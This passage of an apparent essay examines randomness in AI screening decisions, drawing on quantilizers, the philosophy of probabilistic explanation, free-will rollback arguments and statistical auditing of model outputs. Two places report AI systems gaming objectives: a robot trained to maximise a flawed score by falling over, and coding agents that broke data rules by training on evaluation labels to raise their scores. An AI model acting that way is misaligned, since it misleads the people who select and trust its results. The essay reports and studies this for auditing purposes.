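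This plan contains no randomness. Icard notes that someone who could work out the value of every possible sequence of meals would never need to explore at random. That calculation is usually far too hard in practice, and trying things at random is a substitute that takes much less computation. Copycat's random choice of codelets serves the same purpose. A disappointing meal is then justified as part of a series, because the diner who eats it also enjoys the later benefits. Hiring is different, because an employer learns something by interviewing people its scores would have excluded, as Jain and colleagues suggest, but learns little by randomly rejecting someone, and the rejected applicant doesn't benefit from what the employer learns.

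Icard's strongest case for randomness concerns agents with limited memory. A driver will pass 35 stop signs at empty crossings. Running one carries a 10 per cent chance of a fine that costs 20 points, and stopping K times causes wear on the car that costs 1.1ᴷ points. The best plan is to stop 32 times and run three signs, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If the driver can't remember what happened at earlier signs, the only non-random options are always stopping, which costs 28.1, and always driving through, which has an expected cost of 71. Running each sign with a probability of 0.1 has a lower expected cost than either, at about 27.4.

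The averaging argument doesn't apply to this driver. Tossing one coin at the start to choose between always stopping and always driving through would only average 28.1 and 71. A fresh draw at every sign lets the driver stop at some signs and drive through others, which no fixed rule can do without memory. A screening service that handles each application in a separate call may have the same problem. If it is supposed to send one application in ten to a human reviewer, it can't keep count between calls, but it can select each application with a probability of 0.1. This supports the policy and its rate, but gives no reason to single out the particular applications that get the extra review.

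### Not optimising too hard

The averaging argument also assumes that the decision-maker's numbers are correct. If they contain errors, the option with the highest score may be the one with the largest error. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. It presents MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantilizer*, an agent that deliberately stops short of the best-scoring option.

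A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans human traders might make, weighted by how likely they are to make them. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws one of the remaining plans in proportion to its base probability. The plans it keeps had a total probability of q, so rescaling them to add up to one divides each probability by q. The other plans drop to zero. (If a plan straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) Writing γ(a) for the base probability of plan a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer,

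Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does and the score misses, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. One gets the top score by crashing the market, which does €1 million of damage, and the others are harmless. A draw from the base distribution has an expected cost of €1,000. A program that always picks the top-scoring plan causes €1 million of damage. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the best 100 plans and picks the disastrous one 1 per cent of the time, so its expected cost is €10,000, ten times the base figure.

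Taking the best of several samples is simpler, and *explained simply quantilizers* describes it as almost as good. The chance that a given plan appears in N samples is at most N times its base probability, so the expected harm from the best of ten samples is also at most ten times that of the base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The defence of a quantilizer likewise rests on the policy and the base distribution. It doesn't justify the particular plan drawn, and a plan that crashes the market is just as bad if the program drew it properly.

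The bound also has limits. A 1 per cent risk of disaster on each decision becomes a 63 per cent risk of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms, because the top-scoring plans may lack good features that ordinary behaviour has. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise the score made the robot lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but on two they did somewhat worse than a program that imitated all the human demonstrations.

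### Before the toss and after it

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to judging lotteries by expected value alone when fairness is at stake. Suppose a mother has one treat that she can't divide, and she values giving it to her daughter or to her son at 10 points each. A coin toss also has an expected value of 10, so by that measure she should be indifferent between tossing and giving the treat to her daughter. Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives the son a chance. The direct gift is unfair because of how the mother treats her children before the outcome is decided, which the value of the final result doesn't capture.

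If the mother does prefer the toss, she faces a puzzle that Mark Machina described in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). The coin lands in the daughter's favour. The son points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, which she is now about to do. By her own preferences, he says, she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Zollman raises the same difficulty for a father who tosses a coin between his daughter's softball game and his son's concert, and regards it as a serious problem for anyone who strictly prefers a toss to the options it decides between.

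The mother's answer is a good one. If she tossed again whenever her daughter won the first toss, her son's chance would rise from a half to three quarters, which would be unfair. If she gave every loser another toss, she would never hand over the treat. A toss gives the children real chances only if she will act on the result. The daughter getting the treat by winning a fair toss is also a different outcome from her getting it because her mother said so, and the mother can value the two differently. Her preference then makes sense both before and after the toss. The averaging argument is still arithmetically correct, but the toss now leads to outcomes that a direct gift can't produce.

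### From a justified lottery to a justified result

The mother's reply suggests a general argument:

1. She was right to settle the matter by this toss.
2. She carried out the toss as she had announced.
3. The daughter won.
4. Anyone who is right to settle a matter by a draw, and carries it out properly, is right to act on the result.
5. Therefore the mother is right to give the treat to her daughter.

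Spiekermann's work shows that equal probabilities are not enough to make a draw the right way to settle something. In his view, the loser should also be able to accept the argument that the odds were fair and the result could easily have gone the other way. He imagines two 50-year-olds competing for some good, and an official who decides by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to universities. Nobody remembers the numbers, so beforehand each seems to have an even chance. But with a different number the loser would have studied in another city and led a different life, so it is hardly true that the person now complaining could easily have won.

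A useful test for a seed is whether the person affected could easily have had a different result from the same procedure. An applicant whom a system puts on hold because every run starts from seed 42 could not, even if nobody had worked out in advance what seed 42 would do. The employer can justify the decision much better if each case gets a fresh seed from a source nobody controls.

The argument has a more serious problem when the draw includes an option that should have been excluded. Suppose a hospital has one interview place left for a surgical post and draws among five applicants who seem equally good. The seed is fresh, the odds are even and the records are in order, but the winner turns out to have no licence to practise. If the hospital failed to check, it was wrong to hold that draw, and the argument's first premise is false. If the hospital checked carefully but was fooled by a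 skilful forgery, holding the draw was reasonable, but it still shouldn't interview the winner once it knows. So the premise that a proper draw always makes it right to act on the result is false.

The argument is sound if we add that every option in the draw was acceptable in its own right and that nothing learned since has changed this. But the draw then justifies less of the decision, because the employer must establish that each applicant is acceptable before drawing. The draw is a fair way to choose among them, and it gives the employer an answer for the others when they ask why they lost.

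The hospital can strike out the unlicensed applicant and draw again among the other four. Each of them had a 1/5 chance of winning the first draw and a 1/5 × 1/4 chance of winning after a disqualification. Together these make 1/4, the same chance they would have had if the list had been correct from the start. This redraw therefore restores fair odds, which the son's second toss would have distorted. Disliking the winner would not alone justify a redraw.

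### Does ordinary sampling qualify?

Developers have good reasons for sampling from language models, but most of those reasons concern the writing. Ari Holtzman and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), found that searching for the most probable text tends to produce bland and repetitive passages, and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Sampling also allows many different attempts at a problem. If each independent attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of eight will succeed.

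The benefit of making many attempts depends on recognising a good one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simple model in which answer quality follows a bell curve. In such a model, the best of ten answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Those figures assume that the selector can measure true quality. If the measure is flawed, selection favours answers that score well because of the flaws. An employer who runs the screening system once and acts on the answer gets none of this benefit, because there are no other answers to choose from.

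The other justifications don't fit that employer well either. The three answers aren't tied, since the employer values an interview at 10 and a rejection at 1. Nobody set the probabilities to match the strength of anyone's claim. Unpredictability might discourage applicants from tailoring their forms to the system, but the employer would then need to work out which odds achieve that. The employer also learns almost nothing about an applicant by rejecting them at random.

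The quantilizer is the closest fit. A single sample at temperature 1, with no trimming, is a draw from the model's own distribution, so it is as safe as that distribution. An employer can defend using such a draw to screen job applications if it has evidence that the distribution is trustworthy for that task. Fluent writing isn't such evidence. If rejecting a particular applicant would be indefensible, a system that has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting them has a 20 per cent chance of making the wrong decision.

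An employer can keep the advantages of sampled text without leaving the decision to chance. The model could draft a summary of each application, and a person could check the summary against the original and then assess the application under a stated rule. If three applicants tie for the last two interviews and the law allows it, the employer can draw lots among them outside the model.

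## Whether the outcome of a chance step can be explained

When an employer draws lots between tied applicants, the loser may accept that the draw was fair and still ask why the other name came up. The loser has a justification, which is a reason to accept the outcome, but is asking for an explanation of how it came about. Either can exist without the other. A software fault can fully explain a rejection that nobody could defend, while a fair lottery can justify a result even if all anyone can say about how it arose is that one name was drawn first.

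The applicant who had chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and drew "reject" probably wants both. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether such a result has an explanation, mostly using examples from medicine and physics.

### Must an explanation make its outcome likely?

Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) separates explanations that rest on universal laws from those that rest on statistics. In his view, both are arguments that we should have expected the event, so a statistical explanation must make its outcome highly probable. For example, all sodium salts turn a flame yellow, so a crystal of sodium salt had to turn this flame yellow. Almost everyone who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection recovers quickly, so John Jones, who took it, was almost certain to recover quickly.

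A rejection with a probability of 0.2 fails this test, and so would an interview at 0.5. The system had to give one of three answers, and on Hempel's view none of them could be explained. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, makes a similar point about a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel could explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black or at any particular red stop, even though it can't land on red without landing on a particular red stop.

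Hempel also wanted explanations to use the most specific relevant information available, which can reverse the verdict on whether an outcome has been explained. Suppose the log shows that the model's reasoning ended with "the gap rules this applicant out", after which "reject" had a probability of 0.98. Given that sentence, the rejection was probable enough to meet Hempel's test. But the applicant will then ask why the model produced that sentence, which may have been very unlikely when the run began.

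Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, replied that we understand an unlikely outcome of a chance process as well as a likely one. Either way, the explanation is that the process is random and follows a certain law. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that anyone making a decision could treat them as certain, and accepted Hempel's arguments as explanations of those. Railton rightly objects that if understanding comes from knowing the process, the size of the probability shouldn't matter. But Jeffrey's answer still gives the applicant little more than "by chance" and three numbers.

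### Facts that made a difference

High probability isn't enough for an explanation either. *Statistical Explanation* (Salmon, 1971) describes a man who takes vitamin C and gets over his cold within a week, as almost everyone who takes it does. The vitamin C doesn't explain his recovery, because almost everyone who doesn't take it recovers just as fast. In another example, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and avoids becoming pregnant, but the pills don't explain this because he couldn't have become pregnant anyway.

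Salmon's remedy is to look for facts that change the probability. Within a class of cases A, a fact C is *statistically relevant* to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

An explanation starts with a class, such as all runs on this application, and uses relevant facts to divide it into groups. It is complete when no further fact would change the probabilities within any group. Salmon calls such groups homogeneous. The facts must be knowable in principle before seeing the result, since otherwise "runs that ended in rejection" would count as a group.

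In the earlier system that reasons first, 60 per cent of runs open with the applicant's experience and the rest with the employment gap. If the log shows that this run opened with the gap, that fact is relevant because it raises the probability of rejection from 0.2 to 0.35. If the run opened with experience, the probability falls to 0.1. Salmon would say that the opening helps to explain the rejection in both cases.

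This applies even when the opening made rejection less likely. Salmon defends the idea with a game played with two crooked pennies, used equally often. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so the overall chance of heads is a half. If a toss of the 10 per cent penny lands heads, the explanation lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1. Salmon accepts this because he thinks an explanation should gather the relevant factors and need not show that the event was likely. This is good advice for an auditor, because reporting only the factors that favoured rejection would mislead the applicant.

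Salmon also offers a way to measure how much a division into groups achieves. If p is the overall probability and w is the probability in the group a case belongs to, the measure is four times the average of (p − w)². It runs from 0, when the groups make no difference, to 1. An auditor who treats all the draws after the opening as pure chance gets

4 × (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15²) = 0.06

Now suppose the auditor sorts the runs by all their random numbers as well. Every group then has a rejection probability of either 0 or 1, and the measure is

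4 × (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.64

The opening therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between runs. It is relevant, but an employer who presented it as the whole explanation would be exaggerating.

Some relevant facts are only symptoms. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but doesn't cause it. Once we know that atmospheric pressure has dropped across the region, the barometer reading no longer changes the probability of a storm. In Salmon's terms, the pressure *screens off* the reading. Similarly, rejections might be more common after short chains of thought only because runs that open with the gap tend to be short. If length makes no difference among runs with the same opening, the auditor should drop it from the explanation.

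### Deriving the probability from the mechanism

Railton wants an explanation to include the mechanism behind the probabilities. His main example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus, which survives for 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance of a given nucleus decaying in the next minute is tiny. Physicists can derive that chance from quantum theory. For an interval of length t, it is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. To explain a decay, Railton derives this law, notes that the nucleus was of the right kind, deduces its probability of decaying, and adds that it did decay.

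The same pattern fits the applicant:

1. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings give every run on this application a 0.2 probability of ending in "reject".
2. This was a run on that application with those settings.
3. Therefore it had a 0.2 probability of ending in "reject".
4. It did end in "reject".

The last line doesn't follow from the others, and Railton thinks it shouldn't. If it did, the rejection would have been certain rather than a matter of chance. In his view, the four lines explain why an improbable event occurred by showing that it had a real chance of happening and that it did happen.

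If Railton is right, an auditor who knows the mechanism, the probabilities and the result of the draw has nothing left to find. No hidden feature of the applicant would explain why the one-in-five chance came up this time, because if one did, the step would not have been random.

An employer can't explain a rejection just by saying "it was chance", because that supplies only the fourth line. The first line takes the most work. Railton points out that a law connecting falling air pressure with bad weather explains the weather poorly until someone describes how the pressure produces it. Similarly, running the application a thousand times can show that the chance of rejection is about 0.2, but not how the application and the prompt lead to that figure. Nobody can yet give a derivation for a large language model as complete as the one for uranium, so an auditor will usually have only part of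 the explanation Railton describes.

The first line must also be true of the individual case. Suppose the employer uses one version of the model for 60 per cent of applicants, with a 0.1 chance of rejection, and another for the rest, with a 0.35 chance. The overall rejection rate is 20 per cent, but no applicant had a 0.2 chance of rejection. Railton discusses a similar possibility, in which uranium nuclei come in two hidden types with different decay rates. The average rate would correctly predict the behaviour of large samples but be false of every nucleus. If instead the opening of the reasoning is random, the applicant really does have a 0.2 chance of rejection before the run.

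Railton's model is hard to apply to software because he restricts it to truly indeterministic processes. He thinks chance can't explain something that didn't happen by chance. A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, so in the one-word screening system the logged number, 0.85, made the rejection certain. An auditor who has the log can therefore find something that Railton's four lines leave out, and give an explanation that satisfies even Hempel. If the seed came from an indeterministic physical source, Railton's model applies to the choice of seed instead.

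### Why this answer and not that one?

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* helps us understand how the applicant can learn so little from the number 0.85 even though it completes the explanation. Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is usually enormous. A car crash may have happened because of an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. People who pick different items as "the cause" may agree about what happened but have different interests, such as finding something to fix or someone to blame.

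The number 0.85 is part of the causal history of the rejection, but it led to rejection only because the "reject" range began at 0.8. For an applicant whose "reject" range began at 0.9, the same number would have given "hold". That boundary depends on the application, the prompt and the temperature, which people can assess and change. Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory. If someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, the answer "just coincidence" rules out a plot. Similarly, an auditor who tells the applicant that nobody overrode the system's answer has explained something about the rejection.

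Lewis thinks a chance event can have an explanation because he counts causes that only change the event's chances. But he separates the plain question "why was I rejected?" from the *contrastive question* "why was I rejected and not interviewed?" According to Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, Lewis uses this distinction to escape a dilemma. If chance events have no explanations, people must give up many ordinary explanations, since physics suggests that chance is everywhere. If chance events do have explanations, they may no longer seem to be matters of chance. Lewis replies that the plain question can be answered even though nothing explains why a chance process gave one result and not another. Percival argues that a chance event with a substantial explanation can still, in a sense, happen for no reason.

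Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of compromise untenable. He argues that if we can explain undetermined outcomes at all, we can also explain why one occurred and not another. In the applicant's case, an auditor might look for such an explanation by taking only the runs that end in one of the two answers being compared and checking whether the opening changes the share that end in "reject".

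| Runs considered | Share of "reject" against "interview" | Share of "reject" against "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 29% | 40% |
| Runs that open with the gap | 64% | 44% |
| Runs that open with experience | 13% | 33% |

Opening with the gap more than doubles the share of rejections when the alternative is an interview, but hardly changes it when the alternative is "hold". So the opening largely explains why the system answered "reject" and not "interview", but does little to explain why it didn't answer "hold". The applicant should say which alternative they have in mind, and the auditor should explain why the system didn't choose it.

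On a stricter view, a contrastive explanation is possible only if the actual outcome was more probable than the alternative. After the gap opening, "reject" had a probability of 0.35, so it meets this condition when compared with "interview" (0.2) but not with "hold" (0.45). Using the probabilities from before the run, it doesn't meet the condition for either alternative.

Hitchcock's position is more useful to an auditor than refusing to answer contrastive questions at all, since the opening plainly made a difference. But Lewis is right that something remains unexplained. The run had a 60 per cent chance of opening with the applicant's experience, and citing the gap doesn't explain why it didn't. The auditor can look for causes of that earlier draw, but will eventually reach a draw for which the only further fact is a random number.

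### Alice's thousand replays

Philosophers of free will have considered what rerunning the same decision many times would show. Libertarians in this debate believe that people have free will and that it requires some of their choices to be undetermined. Peter van Inwagen's *rollback argument*, published in 2000, challenges the idea that an undetermined choice could be free. Van Inwagen believes in free will himself but finds it a mystery how it could exist.

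*Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020) quotes van Inwagen's thought experiment at length. Alice chooses to tell the truth rather than lie. God then returns the universe a thousand times to its exact state one minute before her choice, letting events run forward again each time. Sometimes Alice lies and sometimes she doesn't. Suppose that after 726 replays she has told the truth in about half. Van Inwagen thinks an observer couldn't avoid the impression that the 727th result will be simply a matter of chance. Nothing distinguishes that replay from the original choice, so the original was a matter of chance too, even if God never replays anything.

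Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the steps roughly as follows:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle at some number as the replays accumulate.
2. If the proportion would settle in this way, lying and telling the truth each had a definite objective probability before she chose.
3. An act that has a definite objective probability beforehand can't be free.
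4. Therefore, if Alice's choice is undetermined, it isn't free.

The second premise is an inference to the best explanation. If Alice lies 35 times in 100 replays, 326 times in 1,000 and 3,076 times in 10,000, a fixed 30 per cent chance of lying would explain the pattern. The third premise rests on a comparison with a biased coin. If a coin toss decided whether Alice lied, the decision wouldn't be up to her.

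Buchak rejects the first premise. The usual reason to expect the proportion to settle is the law of large numbers, but that law applies to repeated trials that already have a fixed probability, and the argument is supposed to prove that Alice's choice has one. If we don't assume this, she might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing forever between about 1/11 and 10/11.

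Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts this criticism but thinks the challenge survives it. If Alice is rational, her reasons must influence her actions. When she judges the case for honesty to be much stronger, her reasons should make her more likely to be honest without guaranteeing it. Her choice then has an objective probability, even if no exact number describes it, and an approximate chance threatens her freedom as much as an exact one. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants Alice's reasons to guide her choice without giving it any probability.

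Others accept the probabilities but deny that they take away Alice's control. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, reports Laura Ekstrom's objection that "chance" has more than one meaning. An event can have a probability below 1 without happening aimlessly. Anton, in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, likewise denies that an undetermined action must be random.

Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, develops this kind of reply with three people who each stop to help an assault victim while hurrying to a business meeting. Anne is torn, and in replays of the moment she helps half the time. Jan firmly believes she should help and has resolved to do so, but she is weak-willed and also helps only half the time. Stan has the same commitment as Jan and helps in 978 replays out of 1,000. Cogley concludes that Anne and Stan have more control than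 Jan, because the pattern of their choices fits what they value. Varying results indicate poor control only when they don't match the person's commitments.

Cogley admits that Anne can't select which option she will take on a given occasion, so his reply defends her control over her pattern of choices but leaves open whether she controls each one. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor claims that an agent controls both. On his view, Alice herself settles each choice, while the probabilities predict how her choices will be distributed over many replays. Bernáth and Tőzsér object that these two claims can't both be true. If Alice settles every result, she settles the whole sequence and so the proportion of lies in it, leaving nothing for the probabilities to explain.

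### How far the comparison with a model goes

Rerunning a language model looks like a practical version of van Inwagen's experiment. An auditor can resample from the same prompt and partly written reasoning, and count the answers. If some runs end in "interview" and others in "reject", the applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference, because they were the same in every run. Researchers use such reruns to find out which steps affected an answer.

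But an exact rollback would restore the random number generator too. If God returned a seeded screening system to its exact earlier state, the system would reject the applicant in all thousand replays. To get varying answers, the auditor has to change the random numbers, so there is always an identifiable difference between a run that rejects the applicant and one that doesn't. In Alice's case, by hypothesis, there is no such difference before she chooses.

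Buchak's objection also does not apply to a standard sampler. The software draws each token from probabilities that anyone with access to the model can read. If the model and settings stay the same and the random numbers are independent, then by the law of large numbers the proportion of rejections will almost certainly converge over many runs. After a long chain of thought, though, even someone who can read the token probabilities has to estimate the overall chance of rejection by counting rejections across runs.

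The random numbers come from a separate component, which an auditor can inspect, test or replace. Shabo imagines a similar device, the Randomizer, which lights a red or a white lamp when a woman named Clara turns a key. It is up to Clara whether a lamp lights, but not which one. Shabo challenges libertarians to say how an undetermined human choice differs from the machine's result. Engineers put such a device in a language model, so its presence there is not in dispute. The objection to O'Connor doesn't apply to the model either. The random number settles each answer, but the probabilities still explain the pattern of answers, because they set how wide a range of numbers leads to each one.

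An auditor doesn't need to ask whether a screening system acted freely, as van Inwagen asked about Alice. An employer who deploys a sampler is in much the same position as the operator of Shabo's machine, who may choose its odds without choosing which lamp lights. The employer didn't choose this rejection but can answer for accepting a system that could produce it. The auditor can then apply Cogley's comparison of commitments with patterns to the employer. If the published criteria make the applicant a clear choice for an interview, a system that rejects that applicant one time in five doesn't follow the criteria, even on the runs when it outputs "interview". If the criteria leave the case open, a mixture of answers may fit them well.

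## Auditing the distribution

To compare an employer's published criteria with what its screening system does, an auditor has to measure how often the system gives each answer. It makes sense for an audit to focus mainly on these probabilities. The employer can change them by rewriting the prompt or switching models, whereas nobody chose the random draw of 0.85 that put one applicant in the "reject" range. The next applicant with a similar application will also face similar probabilities. And most reasons for choosing at random call for particular probabilities. For example, a lottery between two equally needy patients has to give each the same chance, and a quantilizer is only as safe as the distribution it draws from.

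Other runs can show a rejected applicant whether the system treats their application as a clear case or a close one, even though those runs are hypothetical and only one run produced the rejection.

### Adding up the paths to a decision

When a system reasons before it answers, many different texts can lead to the same decision. Its *decision distribution* for a case gives each decision the total probability of all the reasoning paths that end in it. Writing x for the case, d for a decision and r for a complete reasoning text,

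P(d | x) = Σ P(r | x), summed over every r that ends in d

The probability of each text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, after any adjustment for temperature and trimming. In the earlier example where the reasoning opens with either the applicant's experience or the employment gap, the probabilities of the two paths to "reject" add up to 0.2.

The auditor can estimate the whole sum without listing the paths. Each fresh run picks a path with the right probability, so the share of runs that end in "reject" is an estimate of the sum. The runs must be independent and use the same model version, prompt and documents as the original decision. If a service stores its first answer and returns it again, the results will be identical even if fresh runs would vary.

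Feeding each answer into the next prompt also makes the count unreliable. Cui and Yu analysed coin-toss experiments in which the model's prediction sets the odds for the next batch of simulated tosses. If the model always predicts the same proportion of heads as in the last batch, the results will eventually drift to all heads or all tails and stay there. A researcher might then conclude that the model expects coins to be completely biased, even though the procedure produced the pattern.

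### How many runs are enough

Suppose the system would reject a certain applicant 46 per cent of the time, and an auditor runs that application 100 times. For a true rate p and n independent runs, about 95 per cent of such audits will give a figure within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the true rate. Here that is about 0.10, so the auditor will usually count between 36 and 56 rejections. An auditor who counts 46 therefore can't say whether the system rejects this applicant more often than not. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 9,500.

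Rare faults are even harder to detect. A fault with probability p does not appear in n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. An auditor who sees no fault in n runs can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below about 3/n. After a hundred runs without a fault, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at that confidence level. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a fault, and if the fault appears once in that many runs, the bound rises to about 1 in 6,300.

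Those 30,000 runs cover only one application. If the auditor instead ran 30,000 different applications once each, the result would bound only the average fault rate across applicants, and the fault could still be certain for a few people and impossible for everyone else.

An auditor who can read the model's probabilities needs fewer runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes these probabilities as carrying more information than sampled tokens. In the one-word system, a single reading gives the whole distribution. In the system with two openings, the auditor could sample the opening, record the probability of "reject" that follows it (0.1 or 0.35) and average those figures over many runs. This takes about a tenth as many runs as counting rejections to reach the same precision. The advantage mostly disappears when a long chain of thought nearly settles the answer, because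 the final probabilities are then close to 0 or 1. Some providers don't offer the probabilities for their reasoning models.

### Legal questions asked twenty times

Hard court cases are a good test of whether repeated runs agree, because competent judges disagree about them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models which party should win. Each model answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which always samples at temperature 1, gave both answers on 14 of the 50 questions it was given.

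These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. But the figures probably understate how many questions the models answer inconsistently, because twenty identical answers are compatible with a minority answer that comes up as much as 14 per cent of the time. The figures also count a question whose answers split 19 to 1 the same as one that splits 10 to 10, although the difference would matter a great deal to the losing party. An auditor should therefore report the split for each case.

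A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave the same considerations different weight. That is better than a blunder, but it may not satisfy a litigant. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge who had settled a child custody case by tossing a coin. A litigant whose question splits the model's answers 10 to 10 gets the same odds, though either outcome would come with a competent opinion. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, so which litigants face these odds depends largely on which model the court uses.

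Human decisions vary too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe *noise audits*, in which several professionals independently judge the same cases. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent. The typical difference was 55 per cent, roughly the gap between premiums of €8,000 and €14,000. A noise audit, like a count of a model's answers, can measure inconsistency when nobody knows the right answer.

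However, that audit compared underwriters with each other, whereas repeated runs compare one system with itself. It's hard to test a person's consistency by repeating a case, because they may remember it. An employer who wants to know whether its model is less consistent than its recruiters should have several recruiters judge the same applications, rather than assume that they would agree.

### Agents that take different routes

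An AI agent carries out a task in many steps using software tools, so two runs can differ in more ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. Each model tried each task ten times at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the inputs to those tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. The final messages matched exactly less than 5 per cent of the time.

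Only variation in the choice of tools, not in the details, was clearly linked to failure. Agents completed 90 per cent of runs correctly where their tool sequences were most consistent, and 61 per cent where they were less consistent. An auditor who compared the final messages would have concluded that these agents almost never do the same thing twice, and would have missed the variation in tool choice.

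Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in whether an agent succeeds. If p̂ is the share of runs in which it completes a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A test of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, found that consistency remained low even though accuracy had risen a lot. Using five runs makes an unreliable agent look slightly more consistent than it is. A task with an even chance of success scores 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly.

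A newer model was much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. Astra fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives these results a consistency score of about 0.97. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that all agents are erratic. The formula counts the six tasks that Astra never completed as perfectly consistent, so an auditor also needs to report success rates.

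Small numbers of runs can also mislead a company that is choosing between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each finished program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Six combinations of agent and model each did the task 52 times. A typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst average scores. With only three runs of each, comparisons put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

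Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a labelled file meant only for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among them. At that rate, a team that tries three runs has about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a violation, and needs 92 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A team that does many runs and keeps the one with the highest score is quite likely to keep one that broke the rules. An audit of average scores would have missed the violations, so the auditor also needs to know how the team chooses among its runs.

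In the same study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that two agents using the same model cost $0.08 and $1.86 a run. At those prices, the 30,000 runs needed to bound a fault's rate at 1 in 10,000 would cost $2,400 or $55,800 for a single task.

### Testing whether two distributions differ

Suppose the screening system rejects an application 20 times in 100 runs, and 34 times in 100 when the auditor changes only the applicant's name. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use a *permutation test*, which pools the 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and records the difference in rejections. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap tends to arise when the name makes no difference. About 4 per cent of the splits give a gap of 14 or more, which is moderate evidence that the name matters.

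In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar adapt the test to long answers, which rarely match word for word. They use a separate model to score how close two answers are in meaning. They then compare the scores for pairs of original answers with the scores for pairs of one original and one altered answer, and shuffle the answers as before. In one experiment, they asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly when it played a doctor or nurse, but did when it played a comedian. Some smaller models' answers changed significantly even for medical roles.

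The test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores. Two letters to an applicant might differ only by the word "not", and a program could easily rate them as very similar. For a screening system, it is safer to sort the letters by decision first and then compare the counts.

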